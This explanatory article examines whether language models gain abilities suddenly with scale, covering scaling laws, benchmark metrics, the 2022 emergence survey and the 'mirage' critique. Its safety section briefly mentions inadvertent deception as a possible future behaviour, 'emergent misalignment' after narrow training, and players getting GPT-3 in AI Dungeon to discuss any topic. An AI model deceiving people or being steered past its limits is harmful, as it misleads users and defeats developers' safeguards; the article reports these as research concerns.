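# Do language models gain new abilities suddenly as they grow, and can their size be compared with the memory of the human brain?

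## What does it mean for a language model to be large?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It computes how likely each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far, and by repeating that step it can write an essay, answer a question or produce computer code. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. There is no fixed size at which a model counts as large. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), for example, gives no minimum size in its definition. It applies the term to large models that process language, code, images or similar material and are based on the transformer, the network design that nearly all current language models share. The term remained in use because developers kept getting better models by building bigger ones.

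Two claims about the size of language models have spread well beyond the research literature. One is that some abilities appear suddenly as models grow. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of "emergent" abilities, meaning abilities absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. The other claim compares the number of adjustable values in a model with the number of connections in a human brain, and treats both as the same kind of memory. The claims come from different fields, but both assume that a network's size is a guide to what it can do. Judging either claim requires some idea of what is being counted when we measure size.

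### Tokens, parameters and training

A language model works on tokens, which are short strings of characters, often a whole common word and sometimes a fragment of a rare one. The developer fixes the vocabulary, the list of possible tokens, before training begins. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026), the Chinese developer's technical report on its V4 models, gives a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. At every position in a text, the model assigns each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, which is called next-token prediction.

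A parameter is any number that training adjusts, and a toy language model has few enough to count by hand. Suppose its vocabulary has four tokens: "the", "cat", "sat" and a full stop. The input is the current token, written as four numbers, with a 1 for that token and 0 for the others. Two units in the middle of the network each multiply the four inputs by four weights, add the results and another number called a bias, and replace a negative total with zero. This takes 4 × 2 = 8 weights and 2 biases. Four output units, one for each token, then compute weighted sums of the two middle values and add a bias to each, which takes another 2 × 4 = 8 weights and 4 biases. A fixed formula turns the four totals into probabilities for the next token. The network has 8 + 2 + 8 + 4 = 22 parameters, which are often all called "weights", even though some are biases.

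Training starts with the 22 parameters set to random values. If the text reads "cat sat", the training program computes whether raising or lowering each parameter would make "sat" more probable after "cat", and changes it slightly in that direction. It repeats this over all the training data. After training, the parameters stay fixed, and they contain whatever the network has retained from the data.

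The terms for these parts come from biology. A neuron is a nerve cell that receives signals from other cells and, when their combined effect is strong enough, sends a brief electrical pulse down its output fibre. A synapse is the junction through which one neuron acts on another. Its strength changes with experience, and neuroscientists regard such changes as a main physical basis of memory. A unit in an artificial network is a drastically simplified neuron, and the weight on a connection corresponds to the strength of a synapse. People compare parameters with synapses because of this resemblance.

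Besides the number of parameters, the scale of training is measured by the amount of training data, counted in tokens, and by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOPs (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token. Two of these, a multiplication and an addition, are for making the prediction, and about four more are for working out how to adjust the parameter. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and took 3.1 × 10²³ FLOPs to train, according to Wei and colleagues. By the rule of thumb, that implies roughly 300 billion training tokens.

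The three quantities usually rise together, but they don't have to. DeepMind's 2022 model Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters of its earlier model Gopher but used similar compute, because DeepMind trained it on far more text. Wei and colleagues therefore warn that no single measure captures every aspect of scale, and they plot most of their results against training compute.

### Loss and the scaling law

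Training requires a measure of how wrong the model's predictions are. If the model gave probability p to the token that actually came next, the surprise at that token is −ln p, the negative natural logarithm of p. The surprise is 0 when p is 1, about 0.69 when p is one half, and about 3 when p is one twentieth. The loss, or cross-entropy, is the average surprise over all the tokens of a text, so lower is better. A model that spread its probability evenly over 128,000 possible tokens would have a loss of ln 128,000, or about 11.8, and an untrained model starts near that value.

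Loss falls smoothly as models grow. Researchers have traced such curves across more than seven orders of magnitude, as Wei and colleagues note, and a formula fitted to one of them is a scaling law. The simplest version ties the loss L to the number of parameters N:

L(N) = (N/c)^α, with α below zero.

The constant c is fitted to data and is the model size at which the formula gives a loss of 1. The exponent α determines how quickly the loss falls, since a tenfold increase in N multiplies the loss by 10^α, whatever the starting size. The formula assumes that neither data nor compute limits the model. It also implies that the loss approaches zero as N grows, which can't happen with real text because several continuations are often equally sensible. Some fitted laws therefore add a constant below which the loss cannot fall.

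Suppose the exponent is −0.08 and a model with one billion parameters has a loss of 3. Each tenfold increase in parameters then multiplies the loss by 10^−0.08, or about 0.83.

| Parameters | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 3.00 | 5% |
| 10 billion | 2.50 | 8% |
| 100 billion | 2.08 | 13% |
| 1 trillion | 1.73 | 18% |

The last column is e^−L, the probability of a token whose surprise equals the average. A thousandfold increase in size does not quite halve the loss; with this exponent, halving it takes about 5,800 times as many parameters. The loss, which training minimizes, falls smoothly as models grow. Sudden abilities, if they exist, are therefore puzzling, because some test scores apparently do not change as gradually.

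The usual unit of information for comparing memory is the bit. One bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers, and n bits are enough to pick out one of 2ⁿ equally likely possibilities. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, gives the example of the year an institution was founded. If it could be any of about 500 years, specifying the right one takes about 9 bits, since 2⁹ is 512. Loss can also be expressed in bits by using base-2 logarithms, so a loss of 3 becomes about 4.3 bits per token.

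### How researchers test what a model can do

Loss measures how well a model predicts text in general, so it is a poor guide to whether the model can do arithmetic. Researchers test specific abilities like this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. BIG-Bench is a crowd-sourced suite of more than 200 benchmarks. MMLU combines 57 tests on subjects such as mathematics, history and law.

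A model trained only to predict the next token has learned to continue documents, so it may not answer a bare question. In few-shot prompting, the tester puts a few solved examples before the real question, such as "4 + 9 = 13" and "7 + 5 = 12" before "8 + 6 =". This makes an answer in the same format the most probable continuation, without changing the model's parameters. Each example is called a "shot", so a five-shot score comes from prompts with five solved examples and a zero-shot score from prompts with none.

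A model's test score should be compared with the score expected from random guessing. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing would score 25 percent. If the model must write out the answer itself, as in three-digit addition, guessing would score close to zero. When researchers say that a small model lacks an ability, they generally mean that its score is close to what guessing would achieve.

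The score also depends on the metric, the rule that turns a model's outputs into a number. Exact match gives 1 if the whole answer is right and 0 otherwise, so if the correct sum is 5,712, an answer of 5,713 scores 0, just as an unrelated word would. Other metrics give partial credit or use the probability that the model assigned to the right answer. DeepSeek-AI list the metric and the number of shots beside each benchmark result. Their largest V4 model, before any further training for use as an assistant, scores 90.1 on MMLU with five shots and exact match. It scores 88.7 on DROP, a reading test, with one shot and F1, a metric that credits overlapping words. These scores are close but measure rather different things. Much of the argument over sudden abilities is about how changing the metric changes the curve.

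### Total and active parameters, and the largest models of 2026

In a dense model such as GPT-3, every parameter takes part in processing every token. Most of the largest open models now use a different design, called a mixture of experts. Each layer of such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and a routing rule sends each token through only a few of them. The model therefore has two sizes, the total number of parameters and the number of active parameters, which are those used for any one token.

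DeepSeek-V4-Pro shows how much total and active parameter counts can differ. DeepSeek-AI reports 1.6 trillion parameters in total and 49 billion active, and the published dimensions allow roughly the same count by hand as for the toy network. An expert consists essentially of three grids of weights, each 7,168 by 3,072, which together hold about 66 million parameters. Each of the 61 layers has 384 experts to choose from and one more that every token uses. The experts therefore hold 66 million × 385 × 61, or about 1.55 trillion parameters, which is nearly the whole model. A token passes through only seven experts in each layer, which is about 28 billion parameters across all layers. The rest of the 49 billion active parameters are outside the experts.

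This model has less than a third as many active parameters as GPT-3. But the rule of six operations per parameter per token, applied to its 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion training tokens, gives about 10²⁵ FLOPs, some thirty times GPT-3's training compute. The right measure of size depends on the question. Active parameters largely determine the arithmetic per token, but total parameters seem to matter more for stored knowledge. When Li tested models on factual questions graded by obscurity, total parameters accounted for 67 percent of the variation among mixture-of-experts models, and active parameters for 41 percent.

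Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, and the developers state its size. The largest as of early November 2026 came from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the launch announcement of July 2026, describes the model as the first open one to reach 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card lists 104 billion active parameters, with 16 of 896 experts selected for each token. A successor has the same total, according to the page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*. Before Kimi K3, the largest Chinese models were DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the delivery company Meituan's LongCat-2.0, with 1.6 trillion parameters each, according to Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model*.

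The French company Mistral also passed a trillion parameters in October, with Mistral Large 4. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, reported that 49 billion of them are active, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reported that Mistral released the weights later that month.

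| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020, dense) | 175 billion | 175 billion | 100% |
| Mistral Large 4 (2026) | 1 trillion | 49 billion | 4.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other leading closed developers do not publish the sizes of their current flagship models. Outsiders usually infer the sizes from prices and response speeds, a method that Li describes as uncertain by a factor of two or more. Li instead estimates size from how many obscure facts a model gets right, with a wider margin of error of about threefold in either direction. By Li's estimates, several closed models are plausibly larger than the largest open-weight model in the sample, which had 1.6 trillion parameters.

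## Which abilities were reported to appear suddenly?

Researchers reported most of the sudden abilities between 2020 and 2022 in OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla, which are now several generations old. They called the abilities "emergent", a word already used in philosophy and physics. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, trace the word to the English writer George Henry Lewes in 1877.

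### Anderson's idea of emergence

The best-known statement of the idea is *More Is Different* by the physicist Philip Anderson (1972). Anderson accepted that ordinary matter obeys a small set of fundamental laws. He argued that knowing these laws is not enough to work out how a large collection of particles will behave, because new properties appear at each level of complexity. For example, physicists had every law they needed to explain superconductivity, the loss of electrical resistance in some very cold materials, about 30 years before they explained it.

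Anderson's simplest example was the ammonia molecule, a pyramid with one nitrogen atom above three hydrogen atoms. The nitrogen passes through to the other side and back about 30 billion times a second, flipping the pyramid. A similar molecule twice as heavy flips at a tenth of that rate, and nobody has seen a still heavier one flip at a measurable rate. A sugar molecule, with about 40 atoms, never flips. All four obey the same laws. The flipping slows gradually, but the result is a difference in kind, since sugar has a permanent shape and ammonia does not. Anderson also discussed phase transitions, the abrupt changes of state that very large systems undergo, but his idea of emergence did not depend on them.

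Physicists still distinguish novelty from abruptness and unpredictability. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, defines an emergent property by its novelty, meaning that the whole has it but the individual parts do not. He adds that nobody has established whether abruptness or unpredictability is necessary or sufficient for novelty. The language-model literature includes both in its account of emergence.

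### Arithmetic in GPT-3

OpenAI trained GPT-3 in eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced it, reports an arithmetic test with 2,000 random problems of each type, few-shot prompts and exact-match scoring. The largest model solved all of the two-digit additions, 80 percent of the three-digit ones, about 25 percent of the four-digit ones and 9 or 10 percent of the five-digit ones. The next largest, with 13 billion parameters, solved only about half of the two-digit additions and less than 10 percent of each harder type of problem.

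To check whether the model had memorized the answers, OpenAI's researchers searched its training data for the 2,000 three-digit additions and found only 17. The model's wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests it was attempting the calculation.

In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic used this result to illustrate a more general point, that developers could accurately forecast a model's loss but not its specific abilities. On three-digit addition, every GPT-3 model with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 1 percent, while the model with 13 billion scored 8 percent and the one with 175 billion scored 80 percent.

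A model's overall loss can fall smoothly even as it gains an ability suddenly, because any one task is a tiny part of what the model predicts. If one token in a million in the training text were the answer to a three-digit sum, and a larger model cut its loss on those tokens from 5 to 0, its overall loss would fall by 0.000005, too little to notice on a scaling curve. Ganguli and colleagues compared this to the weather, where a single day is much harder to predict than a seasonal average.

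Their other two examples were weaker. Gopher models with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30 percent on MMLU, little better than guessing, and the model with 280 billion parameters scored 60 percent. In a family of Google models that write computer programs, the share of correct programs rose from 6 to 13 percent as size grew from 68 to 138 billion parameters. The gains at smaller sizes had been very small, but this time both the score and the model's size about doubled, a much smaller jump than the one in addition.

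### BIG-Bench and its two scores

With only a few examples, it was hard to say how common such jumps were. BIG-Bench made it possible to compare many tasks, and its creators proposed two numbers to describe how a score changes with size. "Linearity" is high when performance improves steadily, and "breakthroughness" is high when most of the improvement comes at once. The formulas appear in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025):

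Linearity = I / (root mean square of the steps)

Breakthroughness = I / (root median square of the steps)

Each step is the difference in score between one model and the next larger one. I is the difference between the highest and lowest scores, and it is negative if the model with the highest score is smaller than the model with the lowest.

Suppose six models of increasing size score 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 on a task. Every step is 10 and I is 50, so linearity and breakthroughness both equal 5. On another task, the same models score 0, 1, 1, 2, 3 and 50. I is still 50, but the steps are now 1, 0, 1, 1 and 47. The large last step accounts for most of the mean, so linearity falls to about 2.4. It doesn't affect the median, which is 1, so breakthroughness rises to 50.

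Both formulas use the order of the model sizes but ignore the distances between them. A task whose score rises ten points with every doubling in size will look less linear, and more like a breakthrough, if the developer skips several doublings before the largest model.

*Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) followed models through training and plotted their performance on 12 "linearity" and 6 "breakthroughness" tasks against perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) instead of model size. Accuracy on the linearity tasks rose gradually. Performance on the breakthroughness tasks rose steeply once perplexity fell below 8, a loss of about 2.1. The researchers had chosen these six tasks for their breakthrough pattern, so the steep rise is partly a result of the selection.

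### The 2022 definition and its three parts

Wei and colleagues collected the scattered reports. Their definition of an emergent ability requires only that smaller models lack it and larger models have it. In explaining the definition, they added that the score stays near chance until a critical scale and then climbs well above chance, which they likened to a phase transition. They also said that no one could have predicted the climb by extrapolating from smaller models.

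Wei and colleagues reasoned that if small models lack an ability, extrapolating from their scores can't predict its appearance in larger models, but that doesn't follow. Absence in small models, a sharp rise and failed extrapolation can each occur without the other two, as these invented scores show for a test on which guessing would score zero.

| What the scores show | 1 billion parameters | 2 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
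|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only absence in small models | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Only a sharp rise | 20 | 45 | 70 | 95 |
| Only failed extrapolation | 40 | 45 | 50 | 45 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 |

In the first row, the smallest model can't do the task at all, but the score then rises five points per doubling, so the fourth result is predictable from the first three. In the second row, the score climbs very steeply but just as predictably, and the smallest model already has some of the ability. In the third row, the ability is present throughout and changes slowly, but the largest model scored 45 instead of the 55 expected from the trend.

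One ability tested in GPT-3 was nearly absent in the smallest model and improved gradually with size. The task was to unscramble words whose first two and last two letters were left in place. The smallest model solved 2 percent of these, the model with 1.3 billion parameters about 10 percent, and the model with 13 billion about 26 percent. At the same gain per tenfold increase in size, the largest model would have solved 43 percent, close to the 40 percent it did solve. This ability is arguably emergent by the one-sentence definition, even though it did not appear suddenly.

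Wei and colleagues gave no figure for how steep a rise must be to count as emergence, or how close to chance a model must score for an ability to count as absent. Two of them sorted the 210 BIG-Bench tasks by hand. They listed 67 tasks as emergent, 58 on which performance improved smoothly, and 45 on which no model beat chance. The other 40 fitted none of these groups. Of the 67 emergent tasks, 25 emerged with GPT-3 or LaMDA and 42 only with PaLM.

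Researchers can classify the same task differently. Identifying chemical elements in the periodic table is among the smooth tasks on these lists, but Berti and colleagues report that the BIG-Bench team had given it a high breakthroughness score. The emergent tasks also had no obvious common feature. Analogies and word meanings had some of the highest shares of emergent tasks. Arithmetic and mathematics had relatively low shares, even though the discussion of emergence had started with arithmetic.

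### The reported thresholds

Wei and colleagues listed the scale at which each ability emerged. In practice, this was the scale of the smallest tested model that clearly beat chance or, for a prompting or training technique, the smallest that benefited from it. A selection follows.

| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-digit addition, after training to write out the steps | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |
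| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Math word problems with chain-of-thought prompting | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, average of 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

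The thresholds range from 40 million to 540 billion parameters, so some "emergent" abilities appeared in models much smaller than the largest. A threshold is the size at which scores first rise above chance, and a model that reaches it may still do the task badly. GPT-3, for example, is counted as having acquired three-digit addition at 13 billion parameters, where it got 8 percent of the sums right.

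The threshold for similar arithmetic differed between model families. On a BIG-Bench test that combined three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication, GPT-3's score rose sharply at 13 billion parameters and LaMDA's at 68 billion. Training compute does not explain the difference, because a LaMDA model with about 29 billion parameters was trained with as much compute as the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 but still scored close to zero.

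On MMLU, GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing on average, while those with 70 to 280 billion did much better. Wei and colleagues found this striking because it might mean that a model must exceed a certain size to answer questions across many subjects, at least if it cannot look things up. Gains were largest in the humanities and social sciences and smallest in science and mathematics.

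In the Word in Context test, a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, so guessing gives 50 percent. With one solved example in the prompt, even the largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models scored no better than that. OpenAI's researchers suspected that GPT-3 failed because its design bases each prediction only on the preceding text, and they suggested training a similarly large model that could use the text on both sides. PaLM, which has the same one-directional design as GPT-3, beat chance at 540 billion parameters. Chance-level scores up to 175 billion parameters were therefore poor evidence that the design could never work.

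Some of the reported abilities were techniques that helped only large models. The best known is chain-of-thought prompting, in which the solved examples in a prompt include the reasoning as well as the answer. If an example asks how many tennis balls someone has after starting with five and buying two cans of three, its solution states that two cans hold six balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested this technique on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. The technique lowered the score of the 8-billion-parameter PaLM from 4.9 to 4.1 percent but raised that of the 540-billion-parameter PaLM from 17.9 to 56.9 percent. Small models did worse with it than when answering directly because they wrote fluent but illogical reasoning.

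Wei, Wang and colleagues concluded that the technique helped only at around 100 billion parameters. That figure seems rather rough, since in their own results the 62-billion-parameter PaLM improved from 9.6 to 29.9 percent. To check whether the gain came simply from the extra computation of writing a longer answer, they had the models write a row of dots in place of the reasoning. The scores hardly changed from those without the technique.

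### The caveats in the 2022 survey

Wei and colleagues warned that the threshold for an ability is not fixed, and that better data or training might lower it. They already had evidence from 14 BIG-Bench tasks, on which the 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance while the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models did not, although PaLM had fewer parameters and had used less training compute. Training models to follow written instructions had also seemed at first to work only in models with at least 68 billion parameters, but another team soon achieved something similar with an 11-billion-parameter model that had a different network design. Later models have lowered other thresholds too.

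They also noted that exact-match scoring, which gives no credit for a nearly correct sum, might make gradual progress look sudden. To check, they measured LaMDA's loss on the correct answers for six emergent tasks. The loss was already falling at model sizes where the usual score had not improved, so small models were getting better in a way that the score did not measure.

Still, they did not think the metric explained everything. On three tasks with written answers, the jump also appeared under metrics that give partial credit. Jumps also occurred on multiple-choice tasks, which don't require a long answer to be exactly right. Critics soon based their case against sudden abilities mainly on the choice of metric.

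Most model families in the survey had very few large members, a further weakness that Wei and colleagues did not discuss as a caveat. GPT-3 has no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, PaLM came in only three sizes, and Gopher goes straight from 7.1 to 280 billion, a factor of about 39. The data can't show whether Gopher's MMLU score rose steadily across that gap or jumped at some point within it. LaMDA gives better evidence that a rise was steep, because it has 13 sizes, with no gap larger than about threefold among the four largest.

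### Why the claim mattered for safety

Developers learn much about a planned model from smaller, cheaper ones. If none of the small models shows a dangerous ability, testing them gives no warning of it, and the developer may choose safeguards for a less capable system than the one it builds. Ganguli and colleagues raised this concern in 2022. They acknowledged that their own examples, such as addition, were harmless, so they were inferring the danger from how other abilities had appeared. Wei and colleagues listed inadvertent deception and the synthesis of harmful content among the behaviours that future models might develop. In Stanford HAI's *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2022), two of them asked whether new risks might emerge along with new abilities. The phrase "emergent misalignment" refers to broadly harmful behaviour that a model develops after further training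 on a narrow task, which is unrelated to scale.

An ability can also go unnoticed in a finished model. Ganguli and colleagues cited AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3, whose players found they could get it to discuss any topic with the right inputs. Nobody can test every input, so a developer may release a model without knowing most of what it can do.

For safety, whether developers can predict an ability matters more than how suddenly it improves. They have time to prepare for a steep rise if they have forecast it, and even a gradual rise can surprise them if nobody is measuring it.

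## Can the choice of metric make gradual progress look sudden?

Wei and colleagues suspected that exact-match scoring made some gradual progress look sudden. Three Stanford researchers, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, went further in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) and argued that scoring could explain the reported jumps in general. They built a simple mathematical model of the effect, tested it on language models, and then deliberately produced similar jumps in networks that process images.

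They used "emergent abilities" to mean sharp and unpredictable changes in a model family's outputs on a particular task as scale grows. This is narrower than the one-sentence definition of 2022 because it excludes abilities that grow steadily from nothing.

### From smooth loss to a steep score

The argument starts from the scaling law. Since the surprise at a correct token is −ln p, reversing the logarithm turns the loss into p, the chance of producing that token:

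p = e^(−loss) = e^(−(N/c)^α)

As the loss falls smoothly toward zero, p rises smoothly toward 1. Now suppose that the answer to a question is L tokens long (L stands for length here, not loss) and that the metric is exact match, so every token must be right. If each token has the same chance of being right, whatever happens to the others, the chances multiply:

exact match ≈ p^L

If the metric instead counts wrong tokens, its expected value falls in a straight line as p rises. Each token is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected number wrong in L tokens is L(1 − p). For a five-token answer, the two metrics compare as follows.

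| Chance p that a token is right | Loss per token | Exact match, p⁵ | Expected wrong tokens, 5(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.002 | 3.5 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 1.5 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Each of the first three steps raises p by 0.2 and removes one wrong token, but the exact-match score rises by 3 percentage points in the first step, 14 in the second and 42 in the third. Longer answers bend the curve more. With 20 tokens, a model with a p of 0.7 would almost never get the whole answer right, while one with a p of 0.9 would do so 12 percent of the time.

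The argument works only if the loss on the answers falls smoothly and fairly fast. With the exponent of −0.08 used earlier to illustrate a scaling law, raising p from 0.3 to 0.99 would take about 10²⁶ times as many parameters, so the loss on arithmetic answers must fall much faster than that for arithmetic to improve over a realistic range of sizes. A smooth fall in loss on general text also doesn't guarantee that loss will fall smoothly on arithmetic. Schaeffer and colleagues used the power law only as an illustration, but they did assume smoothness. The losses that Wei and colleagues had measured for LaMDA gave some support for this assumption.

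### The assumption that errors are independent

Multiplying the chances is valid only if a mistake on one token doesn't change the chance of a mistake on another. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that this is not true, and in an appendix they call the assumption of a constant error rate "empirically false". They kept both assumptions because the resulting curves looked like the published ones.

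The effect is weaker when errors occur together. In the extreme case, a model gets either all five tokens right or all five wrong. If it gets them right half the time, p is 0.5 and the exact-match score is also 0.5, instead of the 0.03 in the table. Exact match then always equals p, so the bend disappears. Real errors probably fall between this case and full independence.

More recent models give direct evidence against the simple formula. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) tested three models from 2025 on eight kinds of repetitive task, such as reversing a list, at varying lengths, using about 200,000 prompts. A formula of the p^L type did not fit the results well, and their analysis suggested that errors at different positions are correlated. They propose instead that small errors accumulate in the attention mechanism, the part of a transformer that selects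 which earlier tokens to use, until they cross a threshold and the model produces a wrong token. Their formula has two fitted numbers, one for the noise per token and one for how many wrong alternatives are plausible. Under this formula, accuracy stays near 100 percent for short tasks, then falls with length, eventually more slowly than under p^L.

It fitted most of Raju and Netrapalli's data closely but failed completely on one task. They varied task length rather than model size, and their models reasoned in writing before answering. Their results therefore can't show how GPT-3's scores should have changed with scale, but they are a good reason to treat p^L as a rough approximation.

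In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) object to the formula for a different reason. They argue that errors concentrate on a few key tokens, perhaps 5 to 10 percent of a text, where the right choice depends on distant context. If every token in a 100-token answer had a 1 percent chance of error, the whole answer would be right 37 percent of the time. If only nine tokens carried that risk, the figure would be 91 percent. Arbuzov and colleagues combined other researchers' findings and did not measure the error rates of key tokens and other tokens together on any benchmark. Their point matters more for long written answers than for sums, where every digit counts.

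### Small tests and missing sizes

A test with few questions can make a low accuracy look like zero. A model with a 0.3 chance of getting each token right gets about one five-token answer in 400 right. On a test of 100 questions, it has a 78 percent chance of getting none, and the tester might then conclude that it lacks the ability. On 10,000 questions, the same model would get about 24 right.

Schaeffer and colleagues define a test's resolution as the smallest difference in score it can measure, which is 1 divided by the number of questions. They compare it to tossing a coin: after one toss, the estimated chance of heads can only be 0 or 1, even if the coin is fair. Exact match makes the problem worse because it turns moderate values of p into very small scores, which only a large test can distinguish from zero.

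A third factor in their explanation is the shortage of large models, which had also affected the 2022 survey. When they did their experiments, OpenAI offered four sizes of GPT-3 for public use, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, so the largest was about 26 times the size of the next largest.

### Multiple-choice questions

The p^L formula can't explain jumps on multiple-choice tests, where the model makes only one choice. These jumps occur because the grade is a step function, which stays flat and then changes all at once. BIG-Bench's multiple-choice grade is 1 if the model gives its highest probability to the correct option and 0 otherwise. With two options, the grade changes when the probability of the correct option passes one half.

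The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging probability forecasts, has no such step. For a question with two possible outcomes, it is the squared difference between 1 and the probability assigned to the correct outcome, so a lower score is better.

| Probability on the correct option | Multiple-choice grade | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0 | 0.49 |
| 0.45 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.49 | 0 | 0.26 |
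| 0.51 | 1 | 0.24 |
| 0.70 | 1 | 0.09 |

The model improves most between the first two rows and between the last two, but the grade changes only between 0.49 and 0.51, where the model hardly improves.

But a benchmark score is an average over many questions. If models pass the halfway point on different questions at different sizes, the average climbs gradually, even though the grade on each question jumps. The benchmark score jumps only if models pass the halfway point on many questions at about the same size. The step function therefore explains how a jump could arise on a test like MMLU, but not why the grades on so many questions would change together.

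### Rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic

To test their explanation, Schaeffer and colleagues gave the four GPT-3 models two tasks, multiplying pairs of two-digit numbers and adding pairs of four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt. They scored the same outputs in two ways. Under exact match, performance on four- and five-digit answers jumped as the models got larger, but under token edit distance, performance improved gradually with size.

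Token edit distance is the smallest number of token insertions, deletions or replacements that turns the model's answer into the correct one. If each digit is a token and the correct sum is 5712, the answers 5713 and 571 are both at distance 1. The expected distance is roughly L(1 − p), if we ignore the distance added by answers that are too long or too short.

The researchers also generated more test questions. On this larger test, even the smallest model scored above chance under exact match. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the answer got longer, as p^L predicts, so the formula worked fairly well on these short sums even though its assumptions are false.

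Berti and colleagues object that edit distance ignores how far a number is from the correct answer. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724, and a model that answers 2724 is off by 7,000 but has only one wrong token. They also see irregularities in some of the supposedly smooth curves, and they note that Schaeffer and colleagues did not statistically test how well their formula fits the data.

Their strongest objection is to the logarithmic vertical axis on the chart of results from the larger test, where a rise from 10 to 100 percent takes up the same space as a rise from 1 to 10. For longer answers, accuracy still went from under 10 percent in the smaller models to nearly 100 percent in the largest, which Berti and colleagues reasonably call a jump. Adding questions showed that the small models had some ability, but it did not make the exact-match curve gradual, and the p^L formula does not imply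 that it should have.

In a LessWrong discussion of the paper *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, one commenter argued that researchers had chosen accuracy before anyone knew how it would change with scale, whereas critics chose edit distance afterwards to make a known jump disappear. Another replied that partial credit is an obvious idea that doesn't depend on knowing about emergence. Brando Miranda, one of the paper's three authors, made a similar case in a 2024 AIhub interview, *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?*, noting that a school pupil who forgets to carry a one still gets some credit.

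Exact match and partial credit are both useful. Someone who uses a model for bookkeeping needs every digit to be right, so exact match is the relevant score. A developer who wants to know whether small models are improving learns more from partial credit.

### The reported jumps in BIG-Bench

Schaeffer and colleagues could not query most of the other model families with reported jumps, so they analysed published BIG-Bench results. They reasoned that if a jump reflected a real change in what a model could do, it should appear under any reasonable metric. Using a numerical score for suddenness, they found possible emergence under at most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics.

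They also used a hand-compiled list of 67 emergent BIG-Bench tasks from *137 emergent abilities of large language models* by Jason Wei, the lead author of the 2022 survey. The emergent cases fell under only 4 of the 39 metrics, and more than 92 percent of the cases fell under two of those, multiple-choice grade and exact match.

The metric explanation predicts this concentration, but the figures are hard to interpret without knowing how often BIG-Bench used each metric. If most of its tasks used those two metrics, most emergent cases would fall under them even if the metric made no difference. Schaeffer and colleagues do not report that share. Several of the 39 metrics measure gender bias and probably apply to few tasks, so they have little chance of showing a jump in an ability. King (2024), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, a write-up of a reading group's discussion,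 notes that plain accuracy showed no emergence in this analysis, although Schaeffer and colleagues had presented it as prone to false jumps.

Some metrics that give partial credit can produce jumps too. BLEU, a common metric for translation, compares runs of one, two, three and four words in the output with those in a reference text. It multiplies the four results together, so a zero for any of them makes the whole score zero. Schaeffer and colleagues give the example of a three-word output that matches its reference perfectly but scores 0 because it contains no run of four words. In their simulations, a slight increase in errors also made BLEU fall sharply. If BLEU can change this sharply, the sudden improvement in BLEU scores for French-to-English translation that Berti and colleagues cite is weak evidence that emergence persists under a continuous metric.

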